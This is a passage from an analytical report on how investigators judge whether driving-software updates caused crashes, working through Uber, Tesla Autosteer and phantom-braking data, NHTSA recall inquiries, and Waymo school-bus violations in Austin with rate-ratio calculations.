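- **The pedestrian's behaviour.** A car that brakes arrives later, when the person has moved on or perhaps stepped back. Volvo's 20 variations are a reasonable way to handle this, but 17 out of 20 is not an 85% probability of avoiding the collision unless the variations were equally likely.
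- **The sensor data.** Uber's sensors recorded the scene from a car that barely slowed. Once the replayed car brakes, it sees the scene from different positions, and a simulator has to supply the missing views. The moment at which the new software first reacts is therefore more reliable than anything calculated after it.
- **The alternative.** Volvo's simulation altered one element, but Uber could not simply have switched the factory system on, because of the radar interference. The realistic alternatives were to redesign the combination or to drive the car without Uber's system.
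- **The companies' interests.** Volvo was testing its own product. Uber was testing software that it had revised after studying this very crash, so success here says little about how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

The answer can also depend on the choice of alternative. For example, a rough calculation from the log casts doubt on whether the one-second delay caused Herzberg's death. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If the car had braked immediately and as hard as these limits allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast. With no delay and this faster build-up, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, arriving roughly a quarter of a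 second later.

Removing the delay alone might therefore not have saved her. The earlier misclassifications mattered more because they took up more than four seconds when even moderate braking would have stopped the car.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. She had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. These findings are consistent with the log, because the operator's inattention and the software's errors can both pass the but-for test. The NTSB's choice of which to emphasise is partly a judgement about who was supposed to prevent such a crash.

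To test whether an update contributed to a crash, an investigator would run the previous build on the crash data and see whether it also fails. If it does, the update probably made no difference to the crash. The test requires the raw sensor data and a working copy of the old build, both of which the developer usually holds. Uber gave the NTSB its data, but access was far more contentious in the Benavides trial and after the Cruise collision. A later section covers both disputes.

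### When the log points to the driver

A log can also rule out a suspected cause. In July 2026 the NTSB reported on a Tesla Model 3 that had crashed into a home in Texas and killed a woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. If so, an update to Autopilot's steering or braking probably didn't cause the crash.

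Such a finding depends on the pedal reading being accurate, which has long been disputed in cases of sudden acceleration in Teslas. The dispute is about ordinary electronics rather than AI, but an investigator of a software change relies on the same records.

The dispute began in December 2019, when a petition asked NHTSA to recall Teslas for an unspecified defect. The agency reviewed 232 complaints, 203 of which reported a crash, and obtained recorder or log data for 118 crashes. In 97% of these, the data showed the accelerator pressed to at least 85%. In its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), NHTSA found too little evidence to justify further action. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2021), attributed every case with event data to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

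NHTSA also gave an engineering reason to trust the readings. The pedal has two independent sensors, and the voltage from one should be twice the voltage from the other. The main processor uses these signals to control the motor, while a second processor checks them for faults and separately calculates how much force the motor should produce. If the signals disagree, the car cuts the motor's force to zero, so a single broken sensor should stop the car from accelerating.

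### Could the recorder have stored a false signal?

In 2023 an engineer named Belt petitioned NHTSA to reopen the case. *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Belt, 2023) draws on the work of enthusiasts who took apart salvaged Tesla motors and traced the circuits. It proposes an electrical fault that raises the pedal reading while nobody is touching the pedal. The motor, the vehicle log and the event data recorder would then all receive the same false value. If so, investigators can't tell from a log showing the pedal at 95% whether the driver pressed it hard or a fault raised the reading.

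The theory also has to explain why the safety checks would miss the fault. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again* summarises Belt's explanation, which is that a sudden demand for power from an accessory could disturb the car's 12-volt supply in a way that the diagnostics don't recognise as a fault. Comparing the two sensors protects against a fault in either one, but could miss a fault in something they share. Suppose, as a simplified example, that they read 0.5 and 1.0 volts with the pedal released. If one sensor failed and jumped to 1.5 volts, the ratio would be wrong and the car would cut power. But if something tripled both readings, to 1.5 and 3.0 volts, the second would still be twice the first and the comparison would not detect the fault.

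The main question is whether the two sensors share anything that could fail in this way. An outside expert on Tesla hardware, quoted by InsideEVs, replied that the sensors have separate, isolated 5-volt supplies, so a disturbance should not affect both in the same way. That is a good answer if the fault lies in the sensors' power, but a less complete one if the fault arises later, because Belt traced both signals to a single chip that converts them into numbers. A laboratory could test this by disturbing the supply to a real motor controller and watching whether both readings rise together without triggering the checks.

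Records that don't depend on the pedal signal can also test the theory. Many drivers in such cases insist that they were braking. The brake has its own sensor, and according to Autobody News' *Tesla Sudden Acceleration Should be Investigated, Alleges Petition*, Tesla told NHTSA in the earlier case that braking overrides the accelerator if the driver presses both pedals. If a driver remembers braking hard but the log shows no braking, a false accelerator reading doesn't explain the missing braking record. A second fault would have to have kept the braking out of the log at the same moment. The theory fits better when the driver says that neither pedal was pressed. In those cases, a camera pointed at the driver's feet would be more useful than the log.

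NHTSA denied Belt's petition on 4 December 2026, almost three and a half years after opening the review, which by then covered about 2.2 million cars built from 2013 to 2023. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency examined the petition, further material received up to mid-2025, consumer complaints and information it had requested from Tesla. The agency found no basis for linking Belt's theory to the incidents drivers had reported, and considered driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, the likely cause of those it reviewed.

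NHTSA rejected the link between Belt's theory and the reported incidents. That is a conclusion about specific causation in those cases, and it is narrower than a finding that the fault is impossible. Driver error is the better explanation for most of the incidents, given the 2021 results and the need for a second fault to explain the missing braking. But the pedal readings alone can't refute Belt's theory, because it predicts the same readings. The case against it has to rest on the circuit design and on records from other sensors.

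Even when a driver did press the accelerator, investigators still have to find out why. In March 2026 NHTSA denied a separate petition from Costas Lakafossis, who accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but blamed the design of the controls. Lifting a foot off the accelerator noticeably slows many electric cars, so their drivers rarely need the brake. Lakafossis argued that such differences from petrol cars make mistakes more likely. A log can show that a driver pressed the accelerator, but not whether the same driver would have pressed the brake in a car with different controls. To find that out, investigators have to compare how often drivers make the mistake with each design.

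## Can crash rates before and after an update settle the question?

The most direct comparison measures the crash rate of the same cars before and after an update. NHTSA did this in January 2017 for Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, and reported that the crash rate had fallen by almost 40%. Two years later, an outside statistician reanalyzed the same data and found that the rate had risen by 59% in the only cars with complete mileage records.

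### The 40% fall

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, as an over-the-air update for existing cars and as preinstalled software in new ones. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated, identified no defect and closed the case on 19 January 2017.

One paragraph of the closing report concerned crash rates. NHTSA had taken 43,781 Teslas with Autopilot and compared how often their airbags deployed, per mile, before and after Autosteer was on the car. It published the two rates as a chart, and Mental Floss' *Tesla's Autopilot Has Reduced Car Crashes, Government Agency Finds* repeated them for a general audience: 1.3 crashes per million miles before and 0.8 after. The report omitted the counts behind the chart, which came out only in 2018:

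- before: 86 crashes / 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million
- after: 192 crashes / 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million

The rate ratio is 0.81 / 1.33 ≈ 0.61, a fall of 39%.

For two crash counts a and b, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b), which here is √(1/86 + 1/192) ≈ 0.13. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.13) ≈ 1.29 gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.79. The interval lies well below 1, so by the usual test the fall appears unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the calculation allows only for random variation in the number of crashes and treats the mileage as exact.

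Elon Musk tweeted NHTSA's sentence about the fall in crash rates the same day. Tesla cited the finding again in March 2018, after the driver Walter Huang died in a Model X on Autopilot. That May, NHTSA called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. The agency had only wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which would have been a reason to investigate further.

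The 40% figure was open to doubt even without the underlying data. According to a footnote in the 2017 report, the crash rates cover all miles driven after installation, including those the driver steered by hand. Suppose owners used Autosteer for a quarter of their miles and crashes were spread evenly over all miles. Even if Autosteer prevented every crash while it was on, the overall rate would fall by only 25%. A 40% fall would require drivers to use it for at least 40% of their miles, and more if they used it mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

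### 641 days to see the spreadsheet

Randy Whitfield, a statistician who runs Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data on 24 February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. NHTSA promised a response by mid-April but did not send one, and the company sued in June. In July NHTSA denied the request, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court order against the agency, government lawyers released the spreadsheet on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request.

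This outcome was typical at the time. Salon (2019) counted 12 lawsuits for NHTSA records since 2007. Nine had ended, all with rulings or settlements that required the agency to produce records. The 2026 decision in the Washington Post's case, reported by Mealey's, was largely against disclosure, so an outsider repeating Whitfield's exercise for a recent update might get the mileage but not the software versions.

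The lawsuit also revealed the source of the problem. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla had instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. Whitfield's company learned this only from a letter in which NHTSA told Tesla it was withdrawing the data's confidential status.

### Where the missing miles went

If the two readings are equal, the installation must have happened at that mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found equal readings for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, or 13%. The others fell mainly into three groups.

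| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before / million miles | Crashes after / million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal readings | 5,714 | 32 / 42.0 | 64 / 52.8 |
| Two different readings | 8,881 | 36 / 22.7 | 45 / 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 / 0 | 46 / 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 / 0 | 32 / 41.5 |

(The remaining 135 cars add five crashes after installation and hardly any miles. For eleven of them the spreadsheet contains negative mileage, because NHTSA subtracted a reading from zero.)

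The most obvious error is the zero mileage in the last two groups. NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation in these groups but no miles, although a car must have traveled some distance before it crashed. NHTSA had assumed that cars with neither mileage reading had Autosteer from the day of sale, and it treated the unknown earlier mileage of cars with only the later reading as zero.

The second group has a subtler problem. Suppose a car's last mileage reading before installation was 2,000, its next was 9,000 and its final one was 20,000. NHTSA's method counts 2,000 miles before installation and 11,000 after, and drops the 7,000 in between. If the installation happened halfway through that gap, at 5,500 miles, the method misses 64% of the earlier miles but only 24% of the later ones. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, so the method overstates both rates, but it overstates the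 "before" rate much more.

Across the 8,881 cars in this group, the gaps add up to about 58.5 million miles, 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for them. The effect of each problem can be worked out from the published counts, in crashes per million miles:

| Calculation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's totals | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Leaving out the 18 crashes with no miles | 1.05 | 0.81 | −22% |
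| Using only the two groups with miles in both periods | 1.05 | 0.94 | −11% |
| The same, with half of the gap miles added to each period | 0.72 | 0.75 | +4% |

The fall has disappeared by the last row, but that row depends on an arbitrary split. The same two groups would show a fall of 41% if all the gap miles came after installation, and a rise of 70% if they all came before. Quality Control Systems Corp. argues that most of the gap miles came before installation, because the gaps are concentrated among cars with the least recorded mileage before installation. But that pattern doesn't show when Autosteer was installed within each gap. A new car that received Autosteer a week after delivery would also have few earlier miles and a long gap.

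The report calls the 40% fall an artefact of the missing mileage. The data support a slightly weaker but still damaging conclusion, that for most of these cars nobody can tell from the spreadsheet whether the crash rate rose or fell. An error in NHTSA's own report should have raised doubts. It stated that about a third of the cars had been driven before installation, but the odometer readings imply two thirds (28,904 cars). The agency had mistaken missing records for cars that hadn't been driven.

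The direction of the error matters too. NHTSA wanted to screen for a rise in crashes, and missing "before" miles tend to hide one.

### The 59% rise

The 5,714 cars with an exact installation mileage avoid all of these problems. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 per million miles before the update (32 crashes in 42.0 million miles) to 1.21 after it (64 crashes in 52.8 million miles), a rate ratio of 1.59. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/32 + 1/64) ≈ 0.217, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 1.59 / 1.53 ≈ 1.04 to 1.59 × 1.53 ≈ 2.43. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the interval only narrowly excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no change.

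If nothing else explained the rise, a ratio of 1.59 would imply a probability of causation of at least 1 − 1/1.59 = 0.37 for a driver injured after the installation. The ends of the interval give 0.04 and 0.59, which fall on either side of 0.5. So even on the reading least favourable to Tesla, this comparison doesn't establish whether Autosteer more likely than not caused a given crash.

Quality Control Systems Corp. also ran a logistic regression, a method that estimates how several factors change the odds of an event. The company split each car's history into segments before and after installation, 11,428 in total, and tested whether Autosteer predicted an airbag crash after accounting for segment length. The odds of a crash were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer (95% interval 1.57 to 3.8).

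The adjusted ratio of 2.4 is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the model also found that segments with more miles were less likely to contain a crash, the opposite of what one would expect. Twice as many of these cars crashed after installation as before, a ratio of about 2. The later segments were longer, so a normal mileage effect would have lowered that ratio towards 1.59. Because the model's mileage effect was reversed, the adjustment raised it to 2.4 instead. The report acknowledges the problem and suggests that the data may be inaccurate even for these cars, or that a crash may have taken a car off the road and so reduced its mileage. Under either explanation, the simple rate ratio of 1.59 is the safer figure.

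### Why the rise doesn't prove harm

The 5,714 cars averaged about 7,400 miles before installation, compared with 2,600 recorded miles for the cars with a gap, so they were probably older or more heavily driven. Because they are not a random sample, an effect found in them may not hold for the rest.

A more serious objection is survivorship bias. NHTSA asked Tesla only about cars that had Autopilot. A car destroyed in a crash in early 2015 never received Autosteer, so the data omit both the car and its crash, but they include cars destroyed after installation. Leaving out some of the worst early crashes makes the "before" rate too low. Of the 86 cars in the full data that crashed before installation, 83 were later driven with Autosteer. The way NHTSA selected the cars almost guarantees this result, which Quality Control Systems Corp. finds remarkable.

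Survivorship could explain the whole rise if about 19 early airbag crashes are missing from the data because they destroyed the car. At the later rate of 1.21 per million miles, the 42.0 million early miles would have produced about 51 such crashes, but the data contain 32. The missing crashes would be 37% of the early total, which is high but not absurd for collisions this severe.

Other safety features bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Tesla enabled forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking before Autosteer, but some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without them, while all the later miles had them. This difference would make Autosteer look better than it was. The Drive's *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* raises this as a rival explanation for the 40% fall. NHTSA's report had cited an estimate that automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes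 by 40%. But rear-end crashes are only some of the crashes that set off airbags, so automatic braking could hardly have caused the entire 40% fall in airbag crashes.

The crash counts are also doubtful. It is unclear how Tesla would have known about every airbag deployment, particularly after a violent crash in a rural area with no signal. In 2018 Tesla announced a new data stream for recording crashes, which suggests its earlier coverage was incomplete. If Tesla became better at detecting crashes between 2014 and 2016, the recorded crash rate would have risen even if the roads had not become more dangerous.

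A control group would make all these difficulties matter less. Tesla had sold Model S and Model X cars from the same years without Autopilot, and Quality Control Systems Corp. points out that NHTSA could have asked for their crash and mileage data. If the crash rate in those cars had also risen by 59% over the same months, Autosteer would have been an unlikely cause. When an update reaches some cars weeks before others, the cars still waiting for it can serve as a control group. Quality Control Systems Corp. also suggests survival analysis, which follows each car mile by mile and estimates the risk of a crash at each point. This would have required the odometer reading at each crash, which the data don't include.

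The closest thing to independent evidence came from insurance records. In 2018, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body funded by insurers, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims. It found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. These results do not fit well with either a 40% fall or a 59% rise.

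Tesla responded to the reanalysis by saying that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then (Insurance Journal, 2019). This is a fair point about how far the result applies to later software, and Tesla had also changed Autopilot's hardware in October 2016. But Tesla can't use it to defend the 40% figure, which came from the same miles. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, called NHTSA's work "a back of the envelope calculation" by an overworked agency. That seems about right, and the agency could have avoided most of the trouble by publishing the four numbers behind its chart.

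### Twenty crashes after a recall

NHTSA closed a later, much larger investigation of Autopilot on 25 April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 crashes followed three patterns, and 13 of them were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it but did too little to make them pay attention.

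In December 2023, while that investigation was still open, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. The remedy was a software update that made the attention warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It also added an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two, which was meant to make it clearer whether the system was steering.

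On the day it closed the first case, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars that had the update.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car left the road or spun on a slippery surface | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
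| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of the three crash types is almost identical before and after the update, which suggests that the remedy did not remove one type while leaving the others, as an update aimed at accidental cancelling might have done. But the mix would look the same whether the update did nothing or halved all three types.

To tell these apart, NHTSA needs to know how many miles the remedied cars had driven on Autopilot by then. Twenty crashes would be a rate of 0.2 per million miles if they had driven 100 million miles, but 0.05 if they had driven 400 million. The crashes came mainly from reports under the Standing General Order, which, like complaint counts, do not include mileage. In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to make companies report miles travelled and the number of vehicles in use (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Even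 with mileage, the rate would be uncertain because 20 is a small count. A true average of anywhere between about 12 and 31 crashes could easily have produced it.

Investigators can test an update in a laboratory without mileage data. NHTSA's engineers compared cars with and without the remedy and found no difference in when the warnings began if the driver-facing camera was covered. If the warnings start at the same time as before, the update can't have prevented a crash by starting them earlier. The test is not evidence about cars with a working, uncovered camera, or about the weekly suspensions. The engineers also found that a driver could turn the one-pull option on or off while driving. On cars already on the road, it was off unless the owner chose it, so a car could have the remedy installed with one of its five parts turned off.

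### The mileage NHTSA asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), sent to Tesla on 6 May with a deadline of 1 July, asks for almost everything the Autosteer spreadsheet lacked. For each car, Tesla must give the date it sent the update and the date the car installed it. For each crash with Autopilot on in the preceding 30 seconds, it must state the firmware and whether the remedy was on the car. And for every week after 12 December 2023, by model and hardware version, it must divide the fleet's mileage into three parts:

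1. miles with Autopilot in use and the remedy installed;
2. miles with Autopilot in use and no remedy;
3. miles without Autopilot in use.

With the first two, NHTSA can calculate a rate ratio within a single week:

(crashes on Autopilot with the remedy / those miles) ÷ (crashes on Autopilot without it / those miles).

No miles are lost to a gap, and both groups drive in the same week, so a snowstorm affects both. Miles that the driver steered by hand no longer dilute the result. NHTSA's 2026 letter about low visibility leaves out this division by software.

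Comparing cars with and without the remedy would still not be a clean experiment. Cars that install an update late may belong to people who drive less or park where the connection is poor. Tesla also altered the remedy after release, changing how sensitively the car monitored drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, so the cars "with the remedy" would include more than one version of it. Tesla also sent out separate updates, outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and these could explain a fall in wet-road crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla how much it had expected each of these updates to reduce crashes and how large a reduction it had found.

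In the third category, NHTSA asked for miles driven without Autopilot but not for the crashes during them, so it can't tell from this letter whether ordinary driving became safer over the same weeks. It also didn't ask Tesla to split those miles by remedy. If the stricter warnings annoyed drivers into switching Autopilot off, the crash rate on Autopilot might fall while the total number of crashes stayed the same.

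A fast over-the-air recall also leaves few cars without the update for comparison. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had dealt with 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, in its report for the first quarter of 2024. Suppose the remaining 10% then drove 10 million miles on Autopilot while the others drove 90 million, and both groups had one crash per 5 million miles. There would be 2 crashes in the smaller group and 18 in the larger. The rate ratio would be 1, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.23 to 4.3, which is compatible with a remedy that prevents three quarters of crashes or one that quadruples them.

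NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of warnings, with and without the remedy. Because warnings are far more common than crashes, these counts could show within days whether the update changed how often drivers were warned to put their hands on the wheel. Only the crash rates can show whether any extra warnings prevented crashes.

RQ24009 appears to still be open. No closing document or report of a closure had surfaced by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after NHTSA began the inquiry. Fewer than 24,000 of the recalled cars still lacked the remedy at the end of 2025, so any comparison of cars with and without it during the same weeks now has to use Tesla's records from the first months after the recall.

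## What can complaints and bystander video show?

Outsiders can collect some evidence without the maker's cooperation. Drivers send complaints to regulators, and cameras on phones and buses record what cars do in public. Federal regulators have opened investigations of driving software because of such evidence. But complaints depend on drivers choosing to file them, and video doesn't show why a car acted as it did.

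### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car on cruise control suddenly slows with nothing in its way. In November 2021, NHTSA began receiving a stream of complaints about this in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Tesla had begun dropping radar in the middle of that year, so that change was an obvious possible cause.

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. It covered 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. In the typical complaint, according to the closing summary (NHTSA, 2026), the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. The agency identified no crashes or injuries.

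The summary gives enough figures to reconstruct most of the timeline. The 801 in the third row is the total of 1,182 minus the other rows, assuming all the figures cover the same kind of complaint.

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2021 | 99 | Up to 11 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | 32 |
| 17 February 2022 to the end of 2023 | 801 | 8 |
| 2024 | 45 | 0.9 |
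| 2025 | 19 | 0.4 |
| 2026, to the closing | 3 | 0.1 |

The first two rows add up to 314 complaints received by the time the case opened. Journalists reported 354 at the time. NHTSA doesn't explain the difference, but it may since have removed duplicates or complaints about other systems.

In February and March 2022 Tesla released two firmware updates, 2022.4.5.1 and 2022.4.5.17, aimed at unexpected braking. The summary doesn't show whether they reduced complaints, which appear on a quick reading to have risen after Tesla dropped radar and fallen after it corrected the software. Two thirds of the complaints arrived in the 22 months after the case opened, and the summary doesn't divide them by month. The updates may have worked if most of those complaints came in the first few weeks, but if they kept coming at a steady pace until late 2023, something else probably ended them.

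### Publicity and the number of complaints

The number of complaints in any period is the product of three quantities:

complaints = miles driven × phantom braking per mile × share of events that drivers report.

Only the second quantity describes the software. The first was rising because Tesla was still building and selling 2022 models when the complaints began. The third can change suddenly. NHTSA notes that the complaints it received coincided with public events, including the opening of its own investigation, media coverage and a Tesla recall over false emergency braking (21V846).

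Tesla's records show how large such an effect could be. The company held 25,731 reports of the problem. After removing duplicates, the combined total was 25,900, so fewer than one report in twenty had reached NHTSA. If a news story raised that share from 2% to 6%, the agency's count would triple even though the cars' braking hadn't changed. Epidemiologists call this reporting bias. It can also exaggerate a fall, because drivers stop complaining when they get used to a fault or tired of reporting it.

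Even the 25,900 is a count of reports, not cars. NHTSA's summary also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, but not which reports they cover. If they cover all the reports, the file averages about seven reports per car.

An analyst can partly correct for publicity with an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before a change, projects it forward and measures how far the later counts depart from it. For monthly complaints, a simple version is

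log(expected complaints in month t) = log(miles) + a + b·t + c·S + d·P.

Here, a sets the starting level and b is the existing trend. S is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and P is 1 in months of heavy publicity and 0 otherwise. If the fitted value of c is 0.7, complaints per mile after the change were about twice (e^0.7 ≈ 2) the rate expected from the earlier trend and the publicity. This is again a rate ratio, but for complaints rather than harm.

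The method relies on publicity and software changes affecting complaint counts differently over time. Suppose a regulator receives 20 complaints a month about a car model. A news story might raise the count to 60 the next month, after which it drops to 35 and then 22 as interest fades. A faulty update might raise the count to 60 and keep it there until the maker fixes the software.

The dates in PE22002 are poorly suited to this method. The investigation opened in the same month as the first firmware update, and the second update followed a month later, so an analyst could hardly tell whether a drop in complaints came from fading publicity or a successful fix. The radar change is just as hard to assess, because many of the cars in the case were not built until mid-2021 or later and have no earlier period to compare. Someone could still fill the gap in the table, since NHTSA's *Closing Resume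 ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the reference number of every complaint and the agency's public database gives the date of each.

A comparison with radar-equipped cars would have been stronger. Tesla had built the same models with radar until the switch, so NHTSA could have compared complaints per mile driven on cruise control for cars with and without radar during the same weeks. A news story about phantom braking would have reached both groups of owners, although one that blamed the missing radar would have given owners of camera-only cars more reason to complain.

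Investigators could use Tesla's fleet log to measure phantom braking without relying on complaints. Drivers typically responded to phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, so the log should show a sudden loss of speed with no vehicle ahead, followed by an override. Investigators could count these events per mile in both groups.

### What NHTSA decided

NHTSA had some of Tesla's internal data, which it requested in May 2022 and July 2024. Its only published conclusion about radar is that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. This finding supports the suspicion because the data came from Tesla and not only from people who wrote to the agency. But the summary doesn't give rates for cars with and without radar or estimate the size of the effect, so it doesn't establish general causation.

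NHTSA closed the case mainly because it considered the hazard low. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the agency judged that the braking did not bring following vehicles close enough to cause a collision. A rough calculation supports this for drivers who keep their distance. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, the car behind gets about 7 metres closer in that time, while a two-second gap at 65 mph is about 58 metres. A tailgating driver would have much less margin.

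NHTSA didn't decide whether dropping radar caused the braking or whether the updates fixed it. The agency also wrote in its summary that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists. An owner blaming the radar change could therefore cite the agency's sentence about timing but not a finding of cause, and Tesla couldn't cite the closure as proof that the change was harmless.

### A video from Atlanta and the bus cameras in Austin

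Bus cameras recorded another fault more consistently. In September 2025 someone in the Atlanta area filmed a driverless car passing a stopped school bus as students got off. The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The video spread widely, and NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October, citing media reports.

Waymo replied that the school bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A phone video can prove that an event happened, but investigators need the car's sensor data to test such an explanation. Videos also can't show how often the cars fail to stop, because people post the striking encounters and not the thousands in which the car waits.

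The Atlanta video led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to search its own footage. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses had cameras. The cameras send suspected violations to a contractor, whose staff screen them. District police then review the remaining cases and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

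Publicity affects this record far less than it affects complaints, because a camera films a passing car whether or not the subject is in the news. But the cameras record only violations, not how often a Waymo met a stopped bus and waited, so the total number of encounters is unknown.

### A fault with a start date

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) defines the faulty product as the software released on 20 August 2025 and every later release before that of 5 November. Waymo could be this precise because it owns all the cars and knows what software each one is running.

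The report also explains how the fault arose. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. The fault needed both the old feature and the new predictions, which shows that a harmless part of a system can become dangerous when the developer changes a different part.

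Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives the district's higher count of 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, at least seven of the 19 violations fall outside Waymo's explanation. Some may have had another cause, or Waymo may not yet have examined them. The August release also can't have caused violations by cars that had not yet received it. It reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Waymo's first known example of the fault was on 22 September.

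### Violations after the fix

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated its software to address the problem. Two weeks later, Austin ISD (2025) replied that five violations had occurred since that letter and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours, but Waymo declined.

The five violations support the complaint about speed but not the one about whether the software worked. The latest was on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so any of the cars might still have had the old release. Violations after 17 November would be better evidence.

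Further violations soon followed. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* reports one on 1 December, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists others on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB, which was also investigating, added one on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March.

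| Period | Known violations in Austin | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | 14 | August release, on most cars from mid-September |
| 5 to 17 November | 5 | Old and corrected releases |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | 6 | Corrected release on all cars |
| 25 March | 1 | Corrected release or a later one |

These counts show that the problem persisted but not whether it became rarer. There were 19 violations in the 13 weeks to 17 November, or about 1.5 a week. If roughly three of the next eight weeks were school holidays, the six violations to 14 January come to about 1.1 per school week. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.9, so the correction might have removed two thirds of the violations or none of them. The calculation also assumes that Waymo's cars met school buses equally often in both periods.

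Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because the district was counting an entire fleet as one offender. Still, a fault shared by a fleet persists until the company corrects it, whereas a ticket can change one person's driving.

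Waymo preferred to compare its cars with the average human driver. Education Week (2026) reports that in January Waymo's chief safety officer said the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide, more safely than people do. The district had issued over 6,700 citations to all drivers by late November, so human violations were common. But outsiders can't check Waymo's claim without knowing how many stopped buses its cars and human drivers each encountered. Even if the cars are safer than the average driver, they may have become worse after the August release.

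### The answer from Michigan

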